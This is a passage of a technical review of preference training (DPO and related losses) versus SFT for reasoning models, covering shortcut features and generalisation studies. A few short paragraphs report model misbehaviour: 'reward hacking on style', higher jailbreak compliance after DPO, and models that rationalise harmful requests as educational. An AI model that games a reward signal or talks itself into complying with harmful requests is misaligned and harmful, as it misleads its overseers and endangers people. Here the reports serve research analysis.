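The labels were noisy. Only about a fifth of the pairs contained one right and one wrong answer, and the larger model gave the right one in about two thirds of those. Learning still succeeded, as the theorem suggests it can when the chosen traces are better on average than the rejected ones.

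In separate experiments on answering questions with a search engine, pairs from the ZeroSearch family lowered Qwen3-8B's score on one benchmark, MuSiQue, by 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two ZeroSearch models had learned different skills, so the larger one was no longer reliably better. But their repeated runs of other models varied by 3.0 to 3.3 points on MuSiQue, so the drop may be noise.

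### What a wider gap adds

Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected traces and took chosen traces from six models, up to Nemotron-49B. Mathematics scores barely changed when the chosen traces came from stronger models, but STEM and coding scores rose. Nemotron-8B already scored 91.2% on MATH-500, which left less room for improvement in mathematics.

The researchers attribute the gains outside mathematics to the wider quality gap between chosen and rejected traces. To measure this gap, they had a language model score each trace from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including "step coherence", which is whether each step follows from the last. On step coherence, s1-7B's traces scored 0.96 points higher than s1-3B's, and Nemotron-49B's scored 2.08 points higher than s1-3B's.

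Using a better model to generate the chosen traces raises both their quality and the gap, and this experiment does not separate the two effects. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that is part of the STEM test, Nemotron-49B scores 77.0% and Nemotron-8B scores 57.7%. Nemotron-49B's traces could help simply because they come from a better model. Varying the source of the rejected traces while keeping the chosen traces fixed would isolate the effect of the gap.

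### Right and wrong answers in every combination

Lee and colleagues next tested whether the useful difference between chosen and rejected traces is simply that the chosen one has the right answer. They sampled traces from Nemotron-4B for 3,500 problems and trained Nemotron-8B on all four combinations of right and wrong answers. Average mathematics accuracy was about 71.1% before training. It rose the most, to 73.0%, when the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong, and the least, to 71.9%, when both were wrong. Accuracy improved even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right.

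The 1.1-point spread between the best and worst combinations is too small to rank them. The average covers seven benchmarks, three of which have only 30 or 40 problems. Judging by each benchmark's size and the model's accuracy on it, random variation in the sampled answers could give the difference between two averages a standard error of up to about one point.

All four combinations scored higher than the starting model, by 0.8 to 1.9 points, but these gains depend on the same baseline score. If that score was low by chance, every combination would appear to help. The researchers also kept the best-performing checkpoint of each run, which favours the trained models, and reported no repeated runs.

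On STEM questions, scores ranged from 56.6% when the chosen trace was wrong and the rejected one right, to 57.3% when the chosen trace was right and the rejected one wrong. The two combinations with a wrong rejected trace scored slightly higher than the two with a right one. Lee and colleagues take this as a hint that avoiding flawed reasoning transfers better than imitating correct solutions, but all four scores are within one point of each other.

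If the mathematics gains are real, they pose a problem for the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the answer. But wrong traces should contain worse reasoning on average, so training a model to prefer them over right ones should have made it worse, as happened when Geng and colleagues reversed the labels. The improvement may come from something all four runs share, such as DPO training on mathematics traces of any kind. A run that randomly selects which trace in each pair to label as chosen would test this.

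### Selecting pairs by step coherence

Lee and colleagues also tested selecting pairs by the size of the gap in one of the five qualities. They started with 16,500 pairs, each with a chosen trace from s1-32B and a rejected trace from s1-3B, and trained on the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 with the widest gap. The top 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2.0 points on easier mathematics problems and 2.3 points on harder ones. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy on the harder problems was within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with the full set. Selecting by step coherence gave the most consistent results.

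This result is useful for saving computation, but it is weaker evidence that the model learns step coherence. The top 1,000 pairs by step coherence and the top 1,000 by strategy coherence (whether the overall plan is sensible) were 87.1% the same, so any difference between the two criteria comes from about 130 pairs. The study also reports no results for a random subset of the same size. If 5,000 random pairs did as well as all 16,500, the saving would come from redundancy in the data rather than from the choice of pairs.

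The direction of the finding is consistent with the work on faulty steps, because the scoring instructions deduct points for unjustified leaps and invalid transformations.

### Pairs of wrong answers

The hardest case for the hypothesis is a dataset with no correct answers. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, studied four tasks where one wrong answer can be closer to the truth than another. For example, if the shortest path through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than an answer of 11. They discarded all correct answers, had GPT-4o score the rest, and used DPO to train Llama3-8B on 4,000 pairs in which the less wrong answer was preferred.

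The table gives accuracy in per cent when Llama3-8B itself wrote the answers. "Widest tenth" and "widest half" are the tenth and half of pairs with the largest differences in GPT-4o's scores. "True labels" come from a measure that uses the known answer, such as path length.

| Task | Before | Widest tenth | Widest half | True labels | Right over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling blanks from known facts | 55.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 57.6 | 80.5 |
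| Writing biographies | 2.7 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 10.8 | – |
| Commonsense questions | 66.9 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Shortest path | 14.2 | 29.2 | 20.3 | 18.2 | 15.3 |

Yao and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 4.5 points across all their labelling methods. The test sets have only about 62 questions for three tasks and 38 for the fourth, so gains of one or two points are uninformative. The doubling on the shortest-path task is more substantial. Pairs that preferred a right answer to a wrong one worked far better on the blank-filling task, so wrong answers cannot always replace correct ones.

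Accurate labels did not reliably lead to larger gains. On shortest paths, training with GPT-4o's labels on the tenth of pairs with the widest quality gap led to a score 11 points higher than training with the true labels. One likely reason is that the true labels also covered pairs that differed only slightly.

The study tests only half of the hypothesis because it has no SFT run on the less wrong answers. Discarding the correct answers also required knowing which ones were correct. Researchers couldn't do this for problems that nobody can solve, but there would also be fewer correct answers to discard.

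### Where the recipe breaks down

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that the practical claim often fails. They took the preference data for OLMo2-1B, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models, and regenerated the responses using one larger and one smaller model at a time. The original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by an average of 0.14 points. On GSM8K, the original data produced a gain of 6.29 points, compared with 0.50 for the single-pair datasets.

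One of the pairs was Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, so the gap was not obviously too narrow. Curci and colleagues blame consistent differences in style between the two source models, which the next section examines. Some of their pairs, such as Gemma2-27B over Gemma2-9B, also came from two models far stronger than the model being trained, like the 72B-over-32B data that did harm in the earlier experiments. The successful experiment with OLMo-2-7B used responses much closer to the trained model's own level.

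It is still uncertain how poor the chosen responses can be before training on them stops helping. In the Tülu experiments, chosen responses from a model that scored 11.4 points lower on average than the model being trained still produced a gain of 2.1 points. In logistic regression, there is no lower limit on the quality of the chosen teacher, provided that the rejected teacher is even worse and their errors do not overlap. There probably is a limit for language models, because the two responses must differ in a way that matters to the stronger model. Two failed attempts at a hard problem may differ only in mistakes that the stronger model no longer makes.

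The other risk is overshooting, because a preference pair shows which direction to move the model but not how far. With DPO, the distance depends on $\beta$, the learning rate and the length of training. The successful experiments used very small learning rates, such as 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the reasoning traces. Geng and colleagues found that training on part of their 264,806 pairs was usually slightly better than training on all of them, which fits the theorem's prediction of a best stopping point.

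Correctness has an upper limit, but training can keep exaggerating other differences between the chosen and rejected traces, as it did with the bold headings. In some of the Qwen pairs, the 3B model explains its reasoning while the 1.5B model gives only the answer. A little more explanation may improve accuracy, but training can keep lengthening the traces after accuracy stops improving.

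## Surface features that separate chosen from rejected traces

Contrastive training can exaggerate any difference between chosen and rejected traces, including differences unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. If every correct trace in a dataset has its final answer in bold and no wrong trace does, a model can lower the DPO loss by learning to use bold type. Bold type is a shortcut feature here because it correlates with correctness but does not cause it.

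Bold type is a shortcut feature only because it appears at different rates in chosen and rejected traces. A careful reader could find a faulty step, such as the swap of April and May in the Natalia trace, by reading that trace alone. Checking individual steps offers no protection against this shortcut, because bold type is not an error.

### A feature in both traces, or in only one

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO in a simplified model that scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. Some features determine quality, and the others are surface features. In this model, the only property of a pair that affects the DPO loss is the difference between the two responses' features. The first update changes a surface feature's weight in proportion to the feature's average difference between chosen and rejected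 responses across the dataset.

SFT trains only on the chosen traces, so it moves the model towards using a feature as often as those traces do. The table shows what each method learns from four invented datasets.

| Chosen traces with the feature | Rejected traces with the feature | SFT moves the model towards | DPO pushes the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | Neither way |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | Up |
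| 0% | 100% | 0% | Down |
| 60% | 80% | 60% | Down |

When the chosen and rejected traces share a surface feature, SFT on the chosen trace teaches the feature, but its effect largely cancels out in DPO. This is the case in which preference pairs protect a model from learning the feature. The protection is weaker for losses such as CPO, whose SFT term rewards everything in the chosen trace.

When only the chosen traces have the feature, the model learns it under both methods, but SFT has a natural stopping point and DPO does not. In the earlier test with bold headings, the DPO-trained model produced far more of them than the chosen responses contained.

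When only the rejected traces have a surface feature, DPO trains the model to avoid it, even if it is useful. For example, failed attempts might contain "wait, let me check that" more often than successful ones because the model had trouble with the problem. DPO could then discourage checking. Lowering the likelihood of rejected traces can also have more effect on training than raising the likelihood of chosen ones. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports that late in DPO training on reasoning data, the reward for chosen responses stopped growing steadily while the reward for rejected ones fell sharply.

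The last row of the table shows that the methods can have opposite effects. If a model uses the feature 30% of the time, SFT on the chosen traces makes the feature more common and DPO makes it rarer.

Curci and colleagues give a formula for how well a feature predicts which response is the chosen one. If a share $p_c$ of chosen responses and a share $p_r$ of rejected responses have the feature, and the two responses are independent, the accuracy of guessing from the feature alone is:

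$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

A feature that appears in 70% of chosen and 40% of rejected responses can be used to tell them apart with 65% accuracy. An average over the whole dataset can hide a shortcut. Suppose headings appear in 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected mathematics answers, but in 20% of chosen and 80% of rejected coding answers. If the dataset has equal numbers of mathematics and coding answers, headings predict nothing overall, but within each subject their presence or absence identifies the chosen response 80% of the time. A model can easily tell the subjects apart, so it can use the shortcut in both.

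A strong shortcut also keeps a model from learning much else from the pair. If the shortcut alone raises the $\beta$-scaled margin to 5, the pair's weight in the DPO gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.007, about 1% of its original value, whether or not the model has learned anything about the reasoning.

Moya and colleagues prove that surface features generally keep some weight at the end of training, and that more data of the same kind does not remove it. Even a feature that is equally common in chosen and rejected responses overall can gain weight if its difference within a pair varies with the difference in quality. The proof uses a linear approximation that holds only for small margins. In one case that matters for reasoning, solving the same equations gives the surface feature a final weight of zero. This happens when correctness separates every pair by the same amount and the surface feature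 varies between pairs. Answer-checked pairs meet this condition in theory, but a language model cannot read correctness directly from a trace as easily as it can read bold type.

SFT can teach a model a different kind of shortcut, in which it predicts the answer from a surface feature of the problem. Adding written reasoning to the training data does not reliably prevent this. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained models of 140 to 774 million parameters on answers with and without human explanations. In one task, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and words such as "sleeping" often appeared when the sentences contradicted each other. Training on explanations tended to make models more robust to such correlations when there was little training data and less robust when there was more.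 The models wrote each explanation after the answer, so these results may not apply to reasoning traces written before the answer.

### Nine planted features

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared SFT with contrastive training on data containing deliberate shortcuts. They trained instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters using SFT, DPO without an SFT term, and KTO. For each run, they planted one of nine features in 10% or 90% of the training data, which gave 162 trained models. The tests covered a wider range of problems than the contaminated training data.

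The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models. Each cell shows the result with 10% contamination, then 90%.

| Task and planted feature | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct solutions contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
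| Documents: correct answers contain a certain word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Documents: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: answers come from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: every chosen answer is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: responses use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |
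| Instructions: a word limit, with a special word ending each sentence | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Instructions: a banned word, with a special word ending each sentence | 0.0 → 0.0 | 11.9 → 13.3 | 0.2 → 0.6 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that contrastive methods are relatively robust in mathematics, and suggest that comparing pairs helps a model distinguish correct from incorrect numerical steps. They find that SFT is stronger on questions about documents, perhaps because matching the whole answer makes a model attend to the context.

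Several of the planted features are not clean shortcuts. In the paper's sample pair for the date feature, the question asks when a motorcycle racer made his championship debut, so the date is the answer. In the sample pair for the restricted range, the problem requires dividing the result by 20, which gives 1, so the small answer is a property of the problem. The rejected trace does the same correct working but stops before the division.

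### Resistance to shortcuts, or damage from SFT?

DPO's lead over SFT in mathematics does not grow as the shortcut spreads, which suggests that it does not come from resisting the shortcut. With the restricted range, the lead falls from 24.9 points at 10% contamination to 13.6 at 90%, because SFT improves when more of the data is contaminated. With the planted words, the lead barely changes, from 22.4 to 21.4 points. Most solutions to word problems already contain "the" or "in", so planting these words could hardly lower SFT's score by more than 20 points.

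A simpler explanation is that SFT damaged models that were already good at mathematics. Both methods used batches of 512 examples, but SFT ran for three epochs at a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, while DPO ran for one epoch at 3 × 10⁻⁶. The product of epochs and peak learning rate, a crude measure of how far training can move a model, was 20 times as large for SFT as for DPO.

The scores fit this explanation. Geng and colleagues measured 83.7% on GSM8K for the 8-billion-parameter Llama before any further training. In the planted-feature study, whose mathematics problems came from GSM8K, the same model scored between 79.2% and 80.2% after DPO and between 51.0% and 62.6% after SFT. The two studies may have used different prompts and test problems, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop after SFT. Lee and colleagues, who planted no feature, also found that SFT on a weaker model's traces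 harmed a reasoning model, while DPO on pairs from weak models helped it.

The same explanation applies to the document questions. DPO scores stay between 30% and 31% for almost every planted feature, as they would if DPO had barely changed the starting model. SFT scores are higher at 10% contamination, probably because SFT taught the models the kind of answer the dataset requires.

The "no answer" result is the best evidence that SFT picks up a planted pattern. SFT's accuracy fell by 35.7 points when "no answer" was the target response in 90% of its training examples. DPO's fell by only 2.5 points, but this may again reflect how little it trained, since DPO should exaggerate a pattern that appears only in the chosen responses. Contrastive losses are not immune, because KTO, with a slightly higher learning rate than DPO, fell by 10.7 points on average, and its 8-billion-parameter model dropped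 from 29.7% to 6.9%.

Shuieh and colleagues report neither the untrained models' scores nor a control run with 0% contamination. If SFT on clean solutions also scored about 54% in mathematics, the gap would come from SFT itself. If it scored about 78% and fell only when the feature was present, SFT would be more vulnerable to the feature than the other method. The runs should also include SFT with a learning rate chosen on separate problems, so that both methods start from a reasonable clean score.

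It would also help to measure reliance on the shortcut directly. For the restricted range, this could be how often a model gives an answer between 1 and 5 when the right answer is larger. Accuracy alone does not distinguish a model that follows the shortcut from one that has become worse at arithmetic.

### When different models write the two traces

Ordinary preference data can contain patterns similar to planted features. This happens when one model writes the chosen responses and another writes the rejected ones, because anything typical of the first model's writing then correlates with the "chosen" label.

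Curci and colleagues tested how well formatting alone separates chosen from rejected GSM8K answers. They used a simple classifier with 11 features, such as bold text, numbered lists, boxed answers and the number of LaTeX symbols, and left out length. The classifier ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second dataset, a model could satisfy every preference by using formatting alone.

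The share of pairs that the model ranked correctly was about 27 percentage points higher when it was trained on single-pair data than on the original data, which came from many models, yet its benchmark scores improved less. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking on style. But they regenerated all the responses, so the real difference in quality may also have become larger or more consistent, which would make the pairs easier to rank without any reward hacking. They did not remove the style features and retrain, so it remains unproven that those features caused the result.

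In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried removing such features, though in safety training rather than reasoning. They ran DPO on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the chosen responses came from GPT-4o and the rejected ones from the model being trained, the loss fell almost to zero within a few updates, and a linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way complied with 56% of harmful requests in a jailbreaking test, compared with 16% when it wrote both responses and a reward model chose between them.

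Removing the obvious features did not fix the problem. In a version with human-chosen responses, 51% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 49% after matching average length, 60% after stripping formatting marks and 53% after matching relevance to the prompt. With only 100 test prompts, these differences could be due to chance. The model may have learned a shortcut from wording that is harder to remove, or the cause may be something else. The better-performing data came entirely from the trained model, and a reward model that judged safety provided the labels.

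Average scores on general benchmarks changed much less, usually by no more than one or two points, although averages can hide losses on individual tests. For one Mistral model, training with GPT-4o's responses lowered the MMLU score from 47% to 37% and raised the score on a truthfulness test from 39% to 50%.

For long reasoning traces, the evidence suggests that mixing generators is not necessarily harmful. When Lee and colleagues widened the quality gap, science and coding scores rose even if the paired traces came from different model families. Style probably separated those traces too, but the trained model evidently still learned the useful differences. Lee and colleagues did not measure how well style alone predicted which trace was chosen, so the size of the shortcut in their data is unknown.

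### Length

Length is the easiest natural shortcut to measure. In the pairs that Curci and colleagues generated from Qwen models, the chosen response was longer about 82% of the time, with a median difference of over 500 characters. The share was 87% for a Gemma pair, 55% in the original multi-model data, and 44% to 48% in the OLMo 2 pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs still gave much smaller gains than the original data, so length cannot be the only problem.

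DPO is sensitive to length because it adds up log-ratios over tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. A chosen trace of 500 tokens gains 5 and a rejected trace of 300 tokens gains 3, so the margin grows by 2 although the model has learned nothing specific to either trace. If the lengths are swapped, lowering every token's log-probability by 0.01 also widens the margin by 2, so the model can reduce the loss by making both traces less likely.

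This may partly explain why *ChainPrune* (2026) reports that reasoning got worse under DPO when the chosen traces were the shorter ones. It cannot explain why reasoning also got worse under SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens, so a uniform change to every token cancels out. *ChainPrune* instead attributes the decline to the two traces' probabilities tending to rise and fall together.

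Some researchers use the length shortcut on purpose, to make reasoning models use less compute. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) describes using SimPO to train a model to prefer the shorter of two sampled responses to each question, whether or not that response is correct. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces a loss for learning such length preferences from little data. But length is only partly a surface feature in reasoning, because repetition adds nothing while a model that writes too few steps may lose the working it needs to reach the answer.

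### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to sample both traces from the same model, as Pang and colleagues did. Most stylistic habits then appear in both traces, so DPO largely cancels them. Some differences can remain. For example, if the model's failed attempts tend to ramble, length will still predict which trace was rejected.

Minimal edits match the chosen and rejected traces even more closely. Singh and colleagues used altered copies as rejected traces, which should avoid most differences in style between GPT-4o and Gemini, although the edits may introduce detectable patterns of their own. Lahlou and colleagues used random digits, which preserve the wording exactly, but a model may learn to spot absurd arithmetic rather than plausible mistakes. Near-identical traces also increase the risk of likelihood displacement.

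Curci and colleagues used a wider pool of nine generator models, which they sorted into three tiers by benchmark score. They took each chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected response paired with it. The next table shows the average change over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Trained model | Single pairs, averaged | Nine generators | Original data with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
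| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Most of the improvement came from instruction following. On GSM8K, the nine-generator data did better than single pairs for two models and worse for the other two, and on MATH-500 it did better for only one. The experiment therefore gives little support for generator diversity as a remedy in mathematics. Adding generators also cannot remove a shortcut that holds across all models, such as stronger models tending to write longer answers.

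SimPO's averaging is one of several remedies that target length. Another subtracts a penalty for the difference in length between the two responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes SamPO, which samples tokens so that both responses contribute equally to the loss, and LIFT, which adds length instructions to the prompts. According to *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025), existing methods either struggle to control length or make the model worse in other ways. Curci and colleagues used a length-normalised DPO loss, but their single-pair data still gave poor results.

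Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in surface features. Each response in a tie is equally likely to carry the "chosen" label. If $m$ is the margin multiplied by $\beta$, the average loss on a tie is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\frac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

For a tied pair, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the model prefers neither trace. It rises to 1.13 at a margin of 2 in either direction, so training moves the margin back towards zero. Ties penalise the model for using the surface feature, which ordinary pairs reward.

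Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, choose the ties on which a DPO-trained model has the strongest preference, since a tie with no margin has no effect. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two artificial tasks. In one, the model recommended hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age correlated with quality in the training data. In the other, safe responses usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones. The test data reversed both patterns. On the hotel task, training with 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

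Both tasks had a known shortcut and an easy way to change it without affecting quality. Formatting in reasoning traces would be a suitable next test, because a program can strip the bold type and headings from a correct solution and pair the plain version with the original. Length would be harder to test, because a shortened trace may not be as good.

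## Generalisation beyond the training distribution

A model that relies on a shortcut feature can seem competent until the test problems change. How far its performance then drops depends on what changed, and papers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for at least four kinds of shift.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | The same operations, but more of them | Questions about three tables after training on two |
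| Harder problems | The search or method required | Competition problems after grade-school ones |
| Another subject | The knowledge required | Science questions after training on mathematics |
| Another format | The wording of the rules or the form of the answer | Multiple-choice letters after training on numerical answers |

Many tests combine several distribution shifts. A model trained on mathematics and tested on multiple-choice law questions faces a new subject and a new answer format. If it scores badly, it may lack legal knowledge, reason poorly, or write its answer in a form that the grading software cannot read. SFT's test graphs in the star-graph task had the same form as its training graphs, so its failure there was not an out-of-distribution failure.

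The earlier evidence on contrastive training covers two of these shifts. CPO's lead on three-table questions is evidence about a change in the number of steps, and the science and coding gains from wider quality gaps are evidence about a change in subject. Most research on how well SFT generalises compares it with reinforcement learning rather than with contrastive training.

### The claim that SFT memorises

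In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it under different rules. In GeneralPoints, the model must combine the values of four playing cards into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, the model follows written directions through city streets. It used compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rules, so the main shift was in format.

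The reinforcement learning runs started from an SFT checkpoint and used PPO, an online algorithm. A program checked each answer, and the model could revise it after reading the program's feedback. The table shows percentage accuracy under the changed rules. The V-IRL figures are for individual moves.

| Task | Starting point | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
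| GeneralPoints, cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning helped in every case, though only by 3 or 4 points on the card game. The collapse after SFT was larger than these gains. Chu and colleagues still found an initial SFT stage useful because it stabilised the format of the model's output for reinforcement learning.

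### Fixed prompts and missing traces

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause, using GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT with the moves named "up", "down", "left" and "right", a Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles but none when the prompt renamed the moves.

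They then gave the model prompts with the new names but still accepted only the old names. It solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play Sokoban but was ignoring the part of the prompt that had never changed during training. This probably also explains the 1.3% on V-IRL, where a model that keeps answering "north" cannot make a valid move.

The researchers tried two changes to the SFT data. One varied the rules across training prompts, for example by using random words for the four moves. The other added reasoning traces. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates in per cent.

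| Training | Sokoban: as trained | Sokoban: moves renamed as random symbols | Sokoban: larger grid, two boxes | Cards: as trained | Cards: J, Q, K = 5 | Cards: J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | Cards: five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91 | 84 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT on traces | 100 | 22 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
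| SFT on traces, varied prompts | 100 | 100 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90 | 55 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 80 | 22 |

Varied prompts mostly fixed the format failures, and traces helped on harder puzzles. The results also show that the original card test combined two shifts, a new rule and new numbers. With varied prompts and no traces, the model scored 71% when the face cards counted as 5 but 7% when they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Those numbers never appeared in training, so the model had to do more than understand the new rule.

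Varying the prompts also makes the test less of a shift, because a model trained on many random names for "up" is no longer far from its training data when given another. The comparison with reinforcement learning has weaknesses too: the Llama run was a weak baseline, solving only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, and the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests. On five-card problems, Llama did better with reinforcement learning (37%) than with the best SFT recipe (23%).

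The traces came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. Their results therefore show that a model can learn a general solution through the SFT loss, but reinforcement learning helped find that solution.

### Training length, data quality and model size

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how training on mathematics transfers to other subjects. (They are a different team from the one that studied invalid shortcuts.) They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without instruction tuning, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B whose answers had been checked.

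After one epoch of SFT, the model was much better at mathematics, but gained little in coding and science and followed instructions less well. Over eight epochs, scores outside mathematics typically fell and then recovered to above their starting level. Responses became very long during the fall and shorter during the recovery. A comparison that stops SFT early can therefore measure these scores at their lowest. This might have affected the experiment by Lee and colleagues in which one epoch of SFT harmed a reasoning model, although their traces also came from a weaker model.

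The next table shows how the training data affected Qwen3-14B-Base's final scores, in per cent. LiveCodeBench tests programming and IFEval tests instruction following. Countdown is an arithmetic game much like GeneralPoints.

| Training data | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long traces | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
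| Same problems, final summaries only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Same problems, human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long traces | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

Countdown requires almost no scientific knowledge, yet training on it raised the GPQA score by 8.9 points. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned general habits such as backtracking and checking. Training on the human solutions lowered scores even in mathematics, so researchers who used them could wrongly conclude that SFT does not transfer. Model size also mattered, since a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the same long traces gained little or got worse on every benchmark.

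The researchers also compared SFT with GRPO, a form of RLVR that samples several attempts at each problem and scores each against the group's average. Both runs used the same starting model, problems, batch size, maximum response length and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, but results on general abilities were mixed. The researchers did not match total computation, and they caution that GRPO is sensitive to reward design. The SFT model also learned from a larger model's traces, while the GRPO model learned from its own attempts.

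Long-trace SFT improved reasoning but also made three models more likely to comply with harmful requests. SFT on the summaries alone had a much smaller effect on compliance. The models' reasoning often justified complying, for example by calling a request educational. Such justifications appeared in 67.3% of responses to harmful requests after training on long traces, 31.0% after training on summaries and 6.3% before training.

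### Matching the data that reinforcement learning uses

GRPO typically trains on several attempts at each problem, whereas an SFT dataset often has one trace per problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks in science, planning, languages and other areas. GRPO sampled eight attempts per problem and raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

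The SFT traces came from two sources, the stronger Qwen3-14B and the model that GRPO had just trained. The smaller datasets had one correct trace per problem. The larger ones matched GRPO's total number of attempts, with 39,623 correct traces and 98,641 wrong ones. SFT trained the model to imitate the wrong traces in full, including their final answers.

| Source of SFT traces | One correct trace per problem | As many traces as GRPO |
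|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GRPO-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% GRPO-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With enough traces from the right source, SFT matched GRPO. The researchers conclude that SFT can generalise better, but its lead of 0.6 points is about one standard error, and they did not repeat the training with other seeds. With traces from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT remained 7 points behind. As in the Sokoban study, SFT caught up by imitating a model that reinforcement learning had already improved.

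Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods. A language model identified 138 methods in the traces, and larger datasets contained more of the rare ones. They also prove that, in a one-layer model, SFT generalises to methods that are common in its data and fails on rare ones, while reinforcement learning learns every method equally. But the proof assumes that reinforcement learning optimises the exact probability of a correct answer, whereas a real run can reinforce only the methods it samples.

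With computation held fixed, training on fewer distinct traces gave worse results. Ren and colleagues found the opposite in a similar test, where eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. This may be because long traces from a larger model are less like what the starting model would write, and so take several passes to learn. Traces from the GRPO-trained model should already be close to the starting model's own output.

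The averages also partly measure answer format. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options per question, so guessing should score about 10%, but the model scored only 1.1% after SFT on one Qwen3-14B trace per problem. It must often have given answers that the grader could not parse or match. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for 6.3 of the 8.9 points by which that model trailed GRPO.

### Why these results do not carry over to fixed pairs

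None of these four studies trained a model with DPO or CPO. It is tempting to extend their conclusions about reinforcement learning to contrastive training, because both make wrong responses less likely. But online reinforcement learning chooses its training data differently, as its basic gradient shows:

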